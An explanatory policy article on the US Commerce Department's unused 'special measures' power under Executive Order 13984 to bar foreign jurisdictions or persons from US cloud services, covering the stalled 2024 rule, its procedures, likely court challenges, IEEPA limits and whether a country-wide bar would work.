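# The US "special measures" power to bar cloud services to whole foreign jurisdictions

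## What the power is and where it stands

The "special measures" power would let the US Department of Commerce order American cloud companies of any size to refuse customers across an entire foreign country and close their existing accounts. By all indications, Commerce has never used it. President Donald Trump created the power on January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term, in response to foreign hackers who rent servers from US companies and launch attacks from them. The law is fairly clear that the president's order provides for such a ban, but that Commerce cannot impose one until it finishes a rule that it proposed in January 2024 and appears never to have completed. Whether Commerce should impose a ban is a harder question, because it would affect everyone in the country who rents a US server, and most of them will have attacked nobody.

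### Rented servers and the firms that resell them

The power applies to infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which is rented computing power, storage or networking on which customers can run software of their choice. The White House's *Executive Order 13984* (2021) defines IaaS broadly, including free trials, slices of a shared machine ("virtual private servers") and whole machines reserved for one customer ("bare-metal" servers). In its proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security, the arm of the Commerce Department that also runs US export controls, interpreted the definition to include content delivery networks (which keep copies of a website close to its visitors), proxy services and domain name look-up. It excluded domain name registration because registrars don't rent out computing resources.

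American servers appeal to attackers abroad because they are easy to rent and discard. Companies and others who wrote to Commerce in 2021 reported that providers collect no uniform set of data before opening an account, though they normally ask for an email address and a payment method, neither of which proves who the customer is. After an attack, the renter can drop the server, take another and destroy the evidence, often before US officials have completed the legal process for obtaining the provider's records. The Bureau of Industry and Security added that this turnover makes it harder for the government to find the victims and help them repair the damage.

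Foreign resellers, which are foreign persons that buy US IaaS and sell it on, make end customers harder to trace. The American provider knows the reseller, but perhaps nobody knows the end customer, because the reseller may not track identities. An investigator who serves a legal demand on the provider then learns little beyond the reseller's name.

This is the government's account, and it is plausible. How much of the world's hacking depends on rented US cloud infrastructure is a separate question. ITIF, a technology-policy think tank in Washington, complained in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the Biden administration had offered no clear body of evidence for choosing this remedy over others.

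### The order of January 2021

The power rests on a statute and two executive orders. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president restrict transactions involving foreign interests after declaring a national emergency. President Barack Obama declared one over foreign cyberattacks on April 1, 2015, in Executive Order 13694, which he used to freeze the property of people behind such attacks. President Donald Trump later relied on the same emergency to issue Executive Order 13984. The power therefore depends on that emergency, which lapses unless the president renews it each year.

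In Section 1 of Order 13984, Trump directed Commerce to propose a know-your-customer (KYC) rule, which would require providers to collect and verify the identities of foreign persons who open or hold accounts. A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a US permanent resident, an entity organized under US law or a person located in the United States. The definition therefore excludes both a Brazilian student in Boston and an American living in São Paulo.

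Section 2 contains the special measures. A special measure is an order making US IaaS providers refuse, close or put conditions on certain foreign accounts, and there are two kinds:

- A jurisdiction-wide measure applies to foreign persons located in a named country, territory or region. Commerce must first find reasonable grounds to conclude that the place has a "significant number" of foreign persons who either resell US IaaS that attackers use or obtain it directly for attacks.
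- A person-specific measure applies to a named foreign person or company. Here the finding is of a "pattern of conduct" of the same two sorts.

The White House called these attacks "malicious cyber-enabled activities", meaning unauthorized activity that seeks to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems or the data on them. The 2024 proposal tries to set out how Commerce would reach its findings and how many resellers or hackers count as a significant number.

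The order's wording makes the power more flexible than a ban on whole countries. Under either kind of measure, Commerce may impose conditions instead of a prohibition. The order does not list possible conditions, so a stricter identity check for one country's customers, or a bar on resale there, would seem to qualify. Both kinds cover "maintaining" an account as well as opening one, so existing customers could lose service too. A "foreign jurisdiction" can also be any subnational territory or region where someone exercises governing authority, by law or in fact, whether or not the United States recognizes that authority. Commerce could therefore name one province or a breakaway territory without restricting the rest of the country.

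The drafting also leaves a gap between the finding and the ban. Commerce may make its finding about a jurisdiction because of either resellers or hackers who rent directly from US providers. But the paragraph that describes the ban mentions only jurisdictions with a significant number of persons *offering* US IaaS that attackers use, meaning resellers. On a literal reading, Commerce could make a finding about a country with many hackers who rent directly but no culpable resellers, yet could not impose a ban on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security repeated the narrower wording when it summarized the measure in 2024. A court might well read the two passages together and ignore the gap, though a provider or customer fighting a ban would surely point to it.

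Under section 2(e), Commerce may not require any provider to carry out a special measure until 180 days after it has issued the final KYC rule. The power to cut customers off therefore depends on a rule about the otherwise quite different, routine duty to identify them, and every delay to the KYC rule has delayed the special measures too.

### From the order to the 2024 proposal

Trump gave Commerce 180 days to propose both sets of regulations, a deadline that fell in July 2021, under President Joe Biden. On September 24, 2021, Commerce instead published an advance notice, a request for comments that an agency can issue before it drafts a rule. It received 21 comments. Many commenters supported record-keeping duties across a broad range of services but were less supportive of special measures. Some feared that foreign customers would move to non-American providers, and some doubted that the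 measures would work.

The proposed rule followed on January 29, 2024, three years after the order, with comments due by April 29. Most of it concerns KYC. Each provider would write a plan, called a customer identification program, for collecting at least a customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses used to access the account. The bureau dropped national identification numbers, which Order 13984 had also listed, as too burdensome and unnecessary. Providers would verify the identity of foreign customers and of any foreign individual who owns at least 25 percent of a corporate customer or exercises substantial control over it. They would keep the records for two years after an account is closed or last used, and certify to Commerce each year that their plans are up to date. A provider that follows good security practices could apply for an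 exemption. Violations could bring civil or criminal penalties under IEEPA.

The bureau also settled who counts as a US provider for both the special measures and the identity checks. The definition includes American resellers but, as several commenters had asked, excludes foreign subsidiaries of American companies. A jurisdiction-wide measure would therefore not directly bind a US cloud company's foreign subsidiary, although the subsidiary might count as a foreign reseller if it sells capacity that it gets from its parent. Foreign branches remain covered because they are part of the American company.

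By the time the proposal appeared, it also covered a third subject, AI training. In Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023, his general order on artificial intelligence, Biden told Commerce to make US IaaS providers report when a foreign person uses their services to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Attackers might rent American computing power to build such a model and then use it, for example, to find software flaws or write deceptive messages. A report would identify the customer and disclose the existence of the training run. The bureau left the technical threshold for a reportable model to later notices so that it could revise the figure as the technology changed. Biden also told Commerce to make US providers require their foreign resellers to check customers' identities. Under the proposal, a provider would have to end its relationship with a reseller within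 30 days if the reseller failed to keep up these checks.

### What went with Order 14110

Trump revoked Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148. The 2024 proposal relied on Order 14110 and one other order, so the revocation's effect on each part of the proposal depends on which order that part relied on.

The AI-training reports rested only on Order 14110, so they lost their legal basis. The status of the reseller duty is less clear. The bureau proposed it expressly at Biden's direction, which is no longer in force. But section 1 of Order 13984 also calls for procedures to verify any foreign "lessee or sub-lessee", and a sub-lessee is roughly what a reseller's customer is. The bureau had already relied on that phrase to bring American resellers under the rule. Commerce could try to extend it to foreign resellers through the US providers that supply them, but would have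 to expect a legal challenge.

The revocation of Order 14110 removed a way of making foreign resellers check their customers, but the rest survives. Order 13984 is the source of the KYC duty for providers' own foreign customers, the exemptions from that duty and both kinds of special measure. Trump wrote "Reseller Accounts" into both measures in 2021, so the power to cut off foreign resellers does not depend on Order 14110.

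### Status in December 2026

The power's legal basis was in place as of spring 2026. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026), a notice Trump signed on March 24, extends the 2015 emergency for a year beyond April 1, 2026. He lists the orders that he and his predecessors issued under the emergency, and marks Order 14110 as revoked but not Order 13984.

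The rule's status has to be pieced together from the government's regulatory agenda, the periodic list of rules that agencies are working on, where its tracking number is RIN 0694-AJ35. The Federal Register's *Spring 2024 Semiannual Agenda of Regulations* (2024) lists it at the final rule stage, the last before publication. It was still at that stage in the autumn edition, according to *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024), a December 30 report in the trade newsletter Export Compliance Daily. The next edition came after the change of administration, and the rule is absent from the newsletter's list of the bureau's proposed, final and completed rules in *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). A rule on "Cloud Computing Products and Services" does appear, but it belongs to a separate Commerce program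 on the security of the technology supply chain.

The rule's absence from that list does not prove that Commerce dropped it, because the newsletter left out "long-term actions", the category for work that agencies do not expect to advance within a year. *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a summary of the 2026 agenda by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, includes long-term actions and withdrawn rules but lists this rule under neither. That is only weak evidence, since the firm selected rules that affect international trade and could have left this one out. The Department of Commerce's own introduction, *2026 Unified Agenda of Regulations* (2026), names no individual rules.

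The review list kept by the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) is a better clue. This White House office reviews significant rules before agencies publish them. The Bureau of Industry and Security classed the 2024 proposal as significant, so a final version would ordinarily go through OIRA. *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), OIRA's list for September 8, shows two rules from the bureau awaiting clearance, one on critical technologies and the other on exports of space equipment.

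These records include neither a final rule nor a notice of withdrawal. It is unclear from official pages whether Commerce has abandoned the rule or only set it aside, or whether anything changed between September and December 2026. The rule is most likely dormant. Meanwhile, Commerce has turned to export controls to address a related problem, through a November 2026 rule on data centers that supply advanced computing to companies based in China and other listed countries.

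The status of special measures is more certain because of section 2(e). There is no final KYC rule, so the 180-day clock has not started and Commerce has no power to impose a special measure. Had Commerce published the rule on December 5, 2026, no special measure could have bound a provider before June 2027, unless the president amended the order first. The bureau expected to give providers up to a year to set up their identity checks, so a jurisdiction-wide ban could take effect about six months before providers had to have a reliable way of knowing which of their customers it covered.

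## How Commerce would decide, and what those affected could contest

Under proposed section 7.307, the Secretary of Commerce could cut a country's residents off from US servers without first asking them or their government for a response. The Secretary would have to consult other departments, weigh a list of factors and give written reasons. But the people affected would have no right to see the evidence beforehand or to petition Commerce afterwards, so their main recourse would be to sue.

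### From referral to determination

Commerce could open a case itself or take a referral from another executive agency or a US provider. The Secretary, or an official acting for the Secretary, would then evaluate Commerce's own information along with public and other sources. For a whole jurisdiction, the Bureau of Industry and Security listed three factors:

- evidence that attackers have obtained US IaaS from sellers in the jurisdiction, including foreign resellers;
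- the extent to which the jurisdiction is a source of malicious cyber-enabled activity;
- whether the United States has a mutual legal assistance treaty with the jurisdiction (an agreement to gather evidence for each other's investigations), and how US officials have fared when they sought information about activity there that involved US IaaS.

The Secretary could also consider anything else that seemed relevant, and the bureau did not say how much weight each factor would carry. The treaty factor makes practical sense, because an investigator who can get a reseller's records through the local authorities has less need to cut the reseller off. It also means customers could lose service partly because their government never signed a treaty.

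For a named foreign person, Commerce would consider how much that person uses US IaaS for attacks or sells it to others who do. It would also consider how much of what the person sells goes to legitimate business, and whether a lesser action would be enough. The last two factors are safeguards missing from the list for jurisdictions, although a jurisdiction-wide measure would affect far more legitimate customers.

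The next stage, choosing a measure, partly makes up for this. The Secretary would have to consider any significant competitive disadvantage to US providers, any significant harm to legitimate business involving the jurisdiction or person, and the effect on national security, law enforcement investigations and foreign policy. Those factors come from Order 13984, and the bureau added US supply chains and serious effects on US public health or safety. Harm to a foreign hospital that kept its records on an American server would therefore count only as harm to legitimate business or as an effect on foreign policy.

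Before making a finding, the Secretary of Commerce would have to consult the secretaries of state, the treasury, defense and homeland security, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence, but none of them could veto the finding.

The finding requires only "reasonable grounds", which is well short of proof. The bureau was inconsistent about what those grounds must show. One paragraph repeats the "significant number" test from Trump's order, but the opening paragraph says the Secretary must have grounds to conclude that the jurisdiction "is conducting" attacks, which seems to require state involvement. A provider fighting a measure could argue that Commerce must meet both tests.

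The Secretary would then issue an unclassified written determination that summarizes the evaluation and explains how the measure fits Order 13984. Within 10 calendar days, Commerce would notify the House Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, but the measure would not need their approval.

### When a measure would start and end

The bureau gave three different start dates. In the preamble to the proposal, it wrote that a determination would take effect 30 days after publication in the Federal Register, and Mayer Brown's *Department of Commerce Seeks Comment on Proposed CIP Requirement* (2024) repeated that date to clients. In the text of the rule, one paragraph imposes the measure as soon as the Secretary issues the determination, and another gives providers at least 180 days from then before they have to do anything.

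The two paragraphs in the rule text are barely compatible, if a measure exists in law from the first day but binds providers only from day 180. The preamble's 30-day date fits neither paragraph, and a court would normally follow the rule text over the preamble. The White House set only one 180-day delay, after the final KYC rule. The bureau seems to have turned it into a new delay for every measure, perhaps by mistake.

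The choice of date matters because a determination expires 365 days after the Secretary issues it. The measure would bind providers for only 185 days if they can wait 180 days to comply, and for about 335 days under the 30-day version. The Secretary could extend a measure by publishing a notice in the Federal Register that it remains necessary, and the bureau set no limit on the length or number of extensions.

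A six-month wait would give a legitimate business time to move its data to another provider, but it would give attackers the same time, which is a problem for a power aimed at people who switch servers quickly. Commerce would have to set the date in any final rule.

The bureau promised in the preamble to publish determinations in the Federal Register, but the rule text requires publication only for extensions. If a determination were not published, a customer abroad might learn of the measure from a provider's closure notice.

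### The missing hearing

Section 7.307 provides for no advance notice to the customers or governments affected, no hearing and no procedure for asking Commerce to lift a measure. The same proposal gives more procedural protection to providers accused of breaking the rules. Before fining a provider, Commerce would have to explain the alleged violation, allow 30 days for a written petition and decide on the petition within another 30 days.

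The omission looks odder because the bureau said it had consulted the sanctions procedures of the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, which lets people on its sanctions lists petition for removal.

Mistakes are likely enough to justify allowing petitions. ITIF pointed out in 2024 that attackers also hijack legitimate customers' accounts, so Commerce could name a company as an attacker when it was really a victim. The company might have logs to prove it.

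The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposal specifically invited comments on how the Secretary should decide when and how to impose a measure. The Bureau received 522 submissions on the whole rule, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). Several prominent submissions complain about a lack of process, but their complaints concern a different part of the rule, which exempts providers with good anti-abuse programs from KYC duties. Under section 7.306, Commerce could revoke an exemption at any time.

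CCIA (2024), a trade association of technology companies, objected that providers would get no notice if their exemption was revoked and no chance to appeal. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Regulation* (2024) warned that a provider that lost its exemption would suddenly be breaking the law because it had no KYC program. It asked for due process, including a reasonable opportunity to fix the shortcomings. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents hosting companies and data centers, wanted clear standards for revocation, appeal and review. Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked for written, evidence-based reasons and a way to resolve disputes. The US-China Business Council's *USCBC Comment on BIS IaaS KYC Rules* (2024) was concerned that providers have little reason to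 build an anti-abuse program if Commerce can withdraw the exemption at will.

These requests are on behalf of providers facing paperwork and should not be counted as objections to special measures, although section 7.306 expressly allows Commerce to revoke an exemption in order to impose a special measure. Where ITIF's *Comments to the U.S. Commerce Department on Deterring Malicious Cyber-Enabled Threats* (2021) attacks special measures directly, it objects to the breadth of the power and questions whether the government needs it, but does not discuss procedure. The due process objection to section 7.307 therefore rests mainly on the section's text. Still, the institute's reasoning about exemptions also applies to special measures. If a provider should have a chance to fix its program before it loses an exemption, a reseller has at least as good a claim to fix its practices before it loses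 its supply of servers.

Commerce could reasonably reply that six other officials would have a say, the reasons would be public, the measure would lapse after a year and those affected could still go to court. Advance warning could also lead an attacker to destroy evidence. American courts have long distinguished decisions about particular people from general rules. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the Supreme Court held that a state need not hear every property owner before raising valuations across a city. By that logic, Commerce would not owe a hearing to every customer in a country.

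This reply defends some parts of the process better than others. Secrecy is a reason to withhold advance notice from a suspected attacker, though a weak one if providers then have 180 days to act. It doesn't justify refusing a petition once the measure is public. The *Bi-Metallic* argument is also weak for a measure against a specific person, because such a measure depends on accusations about that person's conduct. A petition procedure modeled on the one for sanctions would answer much of the objection with little harm to security.

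### Who could go to court

US providers have the clearest route to contest a jurisdiction-wide measure, which would order them to turn away paying customers. Each violation could bring a civil penalty of up to $250,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and willful violators could face up to 20 years in prison. A provider could sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside agency decisions that are arbitrary or exceed the agency's legal authority. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition cites *Holy Land Foundation v. Ashcroft*, a 2003 appeals court decision, to show that the act covers decisions made under IEEPA.

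But the charity in that case lost, and judges usually defer to the government on national security. IEEPA also lets the government show classified evidence to the judge alone, so a plaintiff might see only Commerce's unclassified summary.

Under a standard clause, Order 13984 creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. This would make it hard to sue over a breach of the order alone, such as a failure to consult one of the six officials. It would not block a suit based on IEEPA or the Administrative Procedure Act. And if Commerce copied the consultation duty into a final rule, as it proposed, a court could hold the department to that rule.

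Foreign customers abroad are in a weaker position, at least under the Constitution. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020), the Supreme Court stated that foreign citizens outside US territory have no constitutional rights. But in *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001), the federal appeals court in Washington held that foreign organizations with property or a presence in the United States were entitled to notice and a chance to respond before the government designated them as terrorists. Renting a virtual server in Virginia would probably not be enough of a presence, though a customer with money and data held there could argue otherwise.

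A foreign customer could still bring a statutory claim, but cost is the more practical obstacle. A student with a $5-a-month server will not hire a Washington law firm. Most customers would depend on a provider to sue, and a large provider might decide that the revenue from a small country did not justify suing the department that licenses its exports.

### The Section 311 precedent

The closest model for special measures is Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. It allows the Treasury to find that a foreign bank or jurisdiction is of "primary money laundering concern" and then impose special measures on American banks that deal with it. The heading of the consultation paragraph in section 7.307 uses similar wording, referring to jurisdictions and persons "of primary malicious cyber-enabled activity concern", a phrase that appears nowhere else in the section. The treaty factor, the "reasonable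 grounds" test and the 10-day notice to Congress also have counterparts in Section 311.

The Treasury has made such findings about at least five jurisdictions. It named Ukraine and Nauru in December 2002. It withdrew the Ukrainian finding within months, after Ukraine changed its laws, and never completed its proposed ban on Nauru. It completed bans against Burma in 2004, North Korea in 2016 and Iran in 2019, all already under heavy US sanctions. This suggests that jurisdiction-wide measures work either as a threat that a government can escape by reforming or as an addition to an existing embargo.

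The parallel is limited because the harshest Section 311 measure restricts correspondent accounts, which American banks hold for foreign banks. Ordinary residents feel the effects through their banks, whereas a jurisdiction-wide measure on IaaS would apply to the residents themselves. The procedures also differ. The Treasury can restrict correspondent accounts only by regulation, so it ordinarily publishes a proposal and takes comments. Under section 7.307, Commerce would impose a ban through the determination, with no comment period.

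FBME Bank's case shows how much a comment period can matter. FBME held a Tanzanian charter but did most of its business in Cyprus. The Treasury made a finding against it in July 2014 and a year later issued a final rule barring American banks from opening or keeping correspondent accounts for it. FBME sued in Washington, and Judge Christopher Cooper blocked the rule on August 27, 2015, the day before it was due to take effect. He found that the Treasury had probably broken the law by not disclosing unclassified material it relied on and by not properly considering conditions on the accounts as an alternative to a ban.

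The Treasury released more of its evidence, took new comments and issued the same ban in March 2016. In September, Cooper sent the ban back again because the Treasury had not properly answered the bank's criticism of how the department used data from suspicious activity reports. The Treasury supplied a fuller explanation that December. Cooper upheld the ban in April 2017, and Tanzania revoked the bank's license the following month.

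FBME's lawsuit delayed the ban for about 20 months and forced the government to explain its decision, but it did not change the result. The delay did not save the business either. Cypriot regulators had taken over the Cyprus branch within days of the 2014 finding. A company that lost its cloud servers could likewise lose its customers long before it won a case.

A challenger to section 7.307 would have fewer arguments, because two of Cooper's three criticisms concerned a comment process that Commerce would not hold. The third, the failure to consider alternatives, would still apply and may be the best argument against a jurisdiction-wide ban. A court could ask why Commerce had not imposed conditions or named the resellers responsible. A challenger could also argue that a ban on a whole country is a rule that requires public comment. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition made a similar argument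 about the bureau's plan to set binding thresholds for AI-training reports without comment. Commerce would probably invoke the Administrative Procedure Act's exemption for foreign affairs.

### What IEEPA exempts

Following every procedure correctly would not give Commerce more power than IEEPA grants. The law gives the president no authority to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials in any format or medium. It separately exempts personal communications that transfer nothing of value.

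Both CCIA and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition invoked the information exemption against the KYC rule, because the bureau's definition of IaaS covers services that transmit content. The argument is weak against identity checks, which make sending information more burdensome but do not stop anyone who passes. It is much stronger against a jurisdiction-wide ban, which could take down a newspaper's website or a university's archive. Both groups also objected that the KYC rule would reach purely domestic transactions, because providers would have to check every customer to find the foreign ones. That objection is weaker against special measures, which apply only to accounts for foreign persons, so the foreign interest that IEEPA requires should usually be present.

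Courts have applied the information exemption to a Commerce ban on hosting. In August 2020, Trump used IEEPA to order a ban on transactions with ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok. Commerce then prohibited American companies from offering the app in their stores and, starting in November, from providing it with internet hosting or content delivery services. Judge Carl Nichols in Washington blocked the app-store ban on September 27. On October 30, Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Pennsylvania blocked the hosting and delivery restrictions in *Marland v. Trump*, a suit by three Americans who made videos for the app. Nichols did the same on December 7. Both judges concluded that TikTok's videos were informational materials and that the government could not evade the exemption by regulating the companies that carried them. Nichols also relied on the exemption for personal communications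 and faulted Commerce for failing to consider obvious alternatives.

*Marland* also matters for standing, because the plaintiffs were Americans whom the ban did not directly regulate. American readers or business partners of a foreign website might try to sue on the same basis.

These rulings are a serious obstacle, but a future court could distinguish them. They were preliminary decisions by trial judges, and President Biden revoked the TikTok order in June 2021 before any appeals court ruled. TikTok mainly carries videos, whereas customers rent IaaS for many other purposes, such as payroll or engineering simulations. Treasury sanctions issued under IEEPA also restricted commercial web hosting for Iran for years. Commerce would be safest exempting publishing and personal communication from any ban, but attackers could then pose as exempt users, because a server that hosts a blog can also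 run an attack.

The Supreme Court's decision on tariffs has limited bearing on special measures. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026, the Court held that IEEPA does not authorize the president to impose tariffs, because a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. Special measures instead prohibit transactions or put conditions on them, and IEEPA expressly mentions prohibition. Three justices in the majority added that a president needs clear authorization from Congress for powers of great economic importance. A provider could cite that reasoning against a ban on a country the size of India, but would have a hard time using it against a ban on a small territory with a few rogue resellers.

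## Whom a jurisdiction-wide bar would hit, and whether it would work

### The case for a bar

The best argument for a jurisdiction-wide bar is that attackers change servers too quickly for the government to act against them one account at a time. By the time Commerce had evaluated an attacker and issued a person-specific measure, the attacker would probably have a new account in a new name. A jurisdiction-wide bar would cover both accounts without Commerce having to know who was behind them.

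This argument is stronger where the local government ignores requests for a reseller's records or shelters the hackers. Acting against the reseller alone may not help for long, because its owners can register another company and sign up with another American provider.

A bar might also work without taking effect. Honest businesses that stood to lose their American servers because of a few resellers would have a reason to press their government to act, and resellers would have a reason to check their customers. Ukraine quickly changed its money-laundering laws when it faced measures under Section 311, which suggests that some governments would give way. But the threat works only on a government that wants its residents to keep American cloud services. A government that censors the internet, or wants to build up its own cloud companies, might welcome a bar.

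### How broad the test is

Commerce could make the required finding about almost any large country. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote "any significant number" of offending foreign persons into section 7.307 but set no minimum number or share of customers. A hundred attackers would suggest a serious problem in a country's hosting business if it had 500 customers, but would be unremarkable if it had five million. Populous, well-connected countries have more customers of every kind, including attackers, so India, Brazil or Germany might meet the test before a small haven for cybercrime did, and their main protection is the Secretary's discretion.

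A country with a busy hosting industry could meet the test because of hackers who live elsewhere but bought from its companies, since part of the test concerns resellers located in the country.

Once the Secretary had made a finding, little in the text would favor a measure milder than a bar. The Secretary would weigh the harm to legitimate business but would not have to consider whether acting against a few resellers would be enough.

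A bar would apply to every foreign person in the jurisdiction, including hospitals, universities and dissidents who keep their websites on American servers to prevent the local police from seizing the sites. It would also apply to American-owned businesses that are organized under local law, but not to local branches of US companies. For example, a Kenyan company wholly owned by an Ohio manufacturer is a foreign person, while the manufacturer's branch office in Nairobi counts as American.

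Moving the Kenyan company's account to its American parent might not help, because the bar also covers accounts that US providers hold "for or on behalf of a foreign person". The bureau's preamble limits this phrase to foreign persons in the jurisdiction concerned. The rule text omits that limit and, read literally, would cover foreign persons anywhere, but a court would almost certainly interpret the rule as including it.

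The number of accounts also understates the number of people affected, because a local bank or bus company may use one account to serve a million customers.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical country, residents hold 50,000 accounts on American servers, 100 of them malicious. Three careless resellers serve 2,000 of the accounts, including 60 of the malicious ones. The holders of the other 40 malicious accounts rent directly from US providers. The table compares a bar on the whole country with measures against particular persons.

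| Measure | Attackers stopped | Lawful accounts closed | Lawful accounts closed per attacker stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar on the whole country | 100 | 49,900 | 499 |
| The same bar, if half the attackers return through another country | 50 | 49,900 | 998 |
| Measures against the three resellers and the 40 direct customers | 100 | 1,940 | about 19 |
| The same measures, if half the attackers return | 50 | 1,940 | about 39 |
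| Measures against the three resellers only | 60 | 1,940 | about 32 |

The person-specific measures look much better, but they require Commerce to identify the 40 direct attackers, which may be impossible, and those attackers can come back too. Even if Commerce identified none of them, it could act against the resellers alone, which would close about 32 lawful accounts for each attacker stopped. Expanding to a full bar would close another 47,960 lawful accounts to reach the remaining 40 attackers, or 1,199 for each.

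This result depends on the attackers being concentrated among a few resellers. If they were spread evenly across all 50,000 accounts, the three resellers would have only four attackers among their customers. Acting against the resellers would then close 499 lawful accounts per attacker, the same number as the bar would.

Some attackers are also more dangerous than others. If one of the 100 accounts controlled ransomware in American hospitals, the Secretary might reasonably accept a high ratio to shut that account down. To judge whether a ratio is acceptable, Commerce would need at least rough estimates of how many customers the country has, how concentrated the attackers are and how many of them would return. Section 7.307 doesn't require any of these estimates.

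### Whether attackers would get around it

A bar on a country works only if providers can tell which customers are there. The most detailed assessment of that problem is *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023), by the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC). The committee concluded that making providers verify foreign customers' identities would be "unlikely to decrease" foreign attackers' abuse of American infrastructure.

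That conclusion needs some care. NSTAC assessed KYC, not special measures, and its version of KYC included national identification numbers, which Commerce later dropped. Executives from Amazon and Broadcom, companies that would bear the cost of regulation, led the work. The members relied on briefings and had no rigorous studies to draw on. Among the briefers, some government officials thought KYC would make it easier to monitor threats, while another said there were no data on whether it would be useful.

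The members' reasoning about disguise also applies to a bar. They found no fast and accurate way to separate foreign customers from domestic ones. An attacker can appear American by using a US virtual private network (which hides the user's real location), an internet phone number and a US postal address. The members warned that extra requirements for foreigners would give attackers more reason to pose as Americans. A bar would strengthen that incentive, because a foreigner who answers an identity check honestly has to do some paperwork, but under a bar would lose the account. Under the 2024 proposal, a customer who passed as American would also escape the rest of the rule.

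ITIF expects attackers to get around a bar by using stolen payment details, shell companies and verified accounts bought from criminals. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* reports that there is already a robust criminal market in stolen logins for cloud accounts, many of them dormant. A stolen account belonging to a US customer would pass any test of location.

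Some of the most dangerous groups don't need to rent servers. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, has used networks of hijacked devices to prepare for attacks on critical infrastructure. A rule about cloud customers would not affect those devices.

A bar would still have some effect. State-backed groups would probably get around it, but petty criminals would face higher costs if they had to buy stolen accounts, and some would give up. A bar should also work better against resellers than against individual hackers, because a company with an office, a website and paying customers cannot easily pretend to be in another country.

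The Bureau of Industry and Security's exclusion of foreign subsidiaries leaves another gap, which may matter as much as disguise. Amazon's cloud customers in most of Europe, the Middle East and Africa contract with a subsidiary in Luxembourg, so a bar on Kenya might not reach a Kenyan company's account unless Commerce also put conditions on the subsidiary as a reseller. The bureau wrote language against arrangements designed to evade section 7.307, but Amazon's contracts with the subsidiary predate Order 13984. A large provider might close the accounts anyway to avoid the risk of prosecution. Smaller American hosts that contract directly with customers everywhere would have to close them.

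### Where the attackers would go

Attackers who did leave American servers could easily rent others, and European hosts were evidently already useful to attackers. In early 2025, Hetzner of Germany was the largest source of web-flooding attacks recorded by Cloudflare, an American internet security company, followed by OVH of France and DigitalOcean of the United States.

Pushing attackers off US servers would have mixed effects on American security. Briefers told NSTAC that attackers might move to foreign providers that refuse to cooperate. The FBI, which relies on American legal process, would then lose access to records, and US companies could no longer spot and stop the abuse themselves. But agencies that collect intelligence abroad might find their work easier. Attackers would also lose one of the main benefits of using US servers, which make foreign traffic look domestic. A victim in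 Texas can block traffic from an unfamiliar foreign host with less risk of blocking its own customers than if the host were in the US.

The size of these effects is hard to estimate because the government has never published a good count of the problem. The Bureau of Industry and Security admitted that it could not calculate the number of attacks with certainty. NSTAC reported that government briefers could not say specifically which kinds of abuse worried them most. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition complained in 2024 that, three years after Order 13984, there were still no reliable data on which rented services attackers used or how much harm they did.

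More recent company figures show that abuse is common but do not fill this gap. Microsoft reported in April 2025 that it was blocking about 1.6 million bot sign-up attempts an hour, a figure not limited to cloud servers. Cloudflare's rankings show which networks attacks came from, but not where the people renting the servers lived, which Commerce would need to know to make a finding about a country.

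### What US providers could lose

Losing one small country's business would barely affect the largest American providers. The greater risk is that customers elsewhere would wonder whether their country would be barred next and, as some commenters feared in 2021, move to foreign providers. ITIF argued that foreign customers already worried about US government access to their data, and that a broad power over their accounts would add to that worry, particularly in Europe.

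Most of the industry's later warnings concern other parts of the rule. In a joint letter in 2024, CCIA and ten other associations, including Japanese and German business groups, predicted that KYC would undermine trust in American providers and increase tension with the European Union over privacy. The Consumer Technology Association (2024) feared that reports on AI training would push AI companies toward foreign providers. These groups represent companies that would have to comply, and their claims are predictions. Still, a ban affects a customer more than filling in a form does, so anyone who accepts the warnings about KYC should worry more about a ban.

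American companies have a lot of business to lose. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held a little over 60 percent of the world market for cloud infrastructure in 2025. In Europe they held about 70 percent, and local companies about 15 percent. Their dominance also protects them for a while, because moving a large company's systems to another provider is slow and expensive, and few rivals offer the same range of services.

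At first, customers are more likely to add a provider from another country than to drop their American one. The US-China Business Council cites a Mexican law that requires electronic payment companies to keep access to cloud providers from more than one jurisdiction. If other governments copied it, American companies would lose some, but not all, of many customers' business.

In poorer countries, a bar would probably benefit Chinese providers. Both NSTAC and the US-China Business Council expected Alibaba and Huawei to gain from KYC rules, especially in emerging markets where customers worry less about Chinese data collection. A full bar would give the two companies a bigger opportunity, because customers in the country could no longer choose an American provider at all. It could also make US investigators' work harder, because they would have little hope of getting records from a Chinese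 provider.

### European fears of a cut-off

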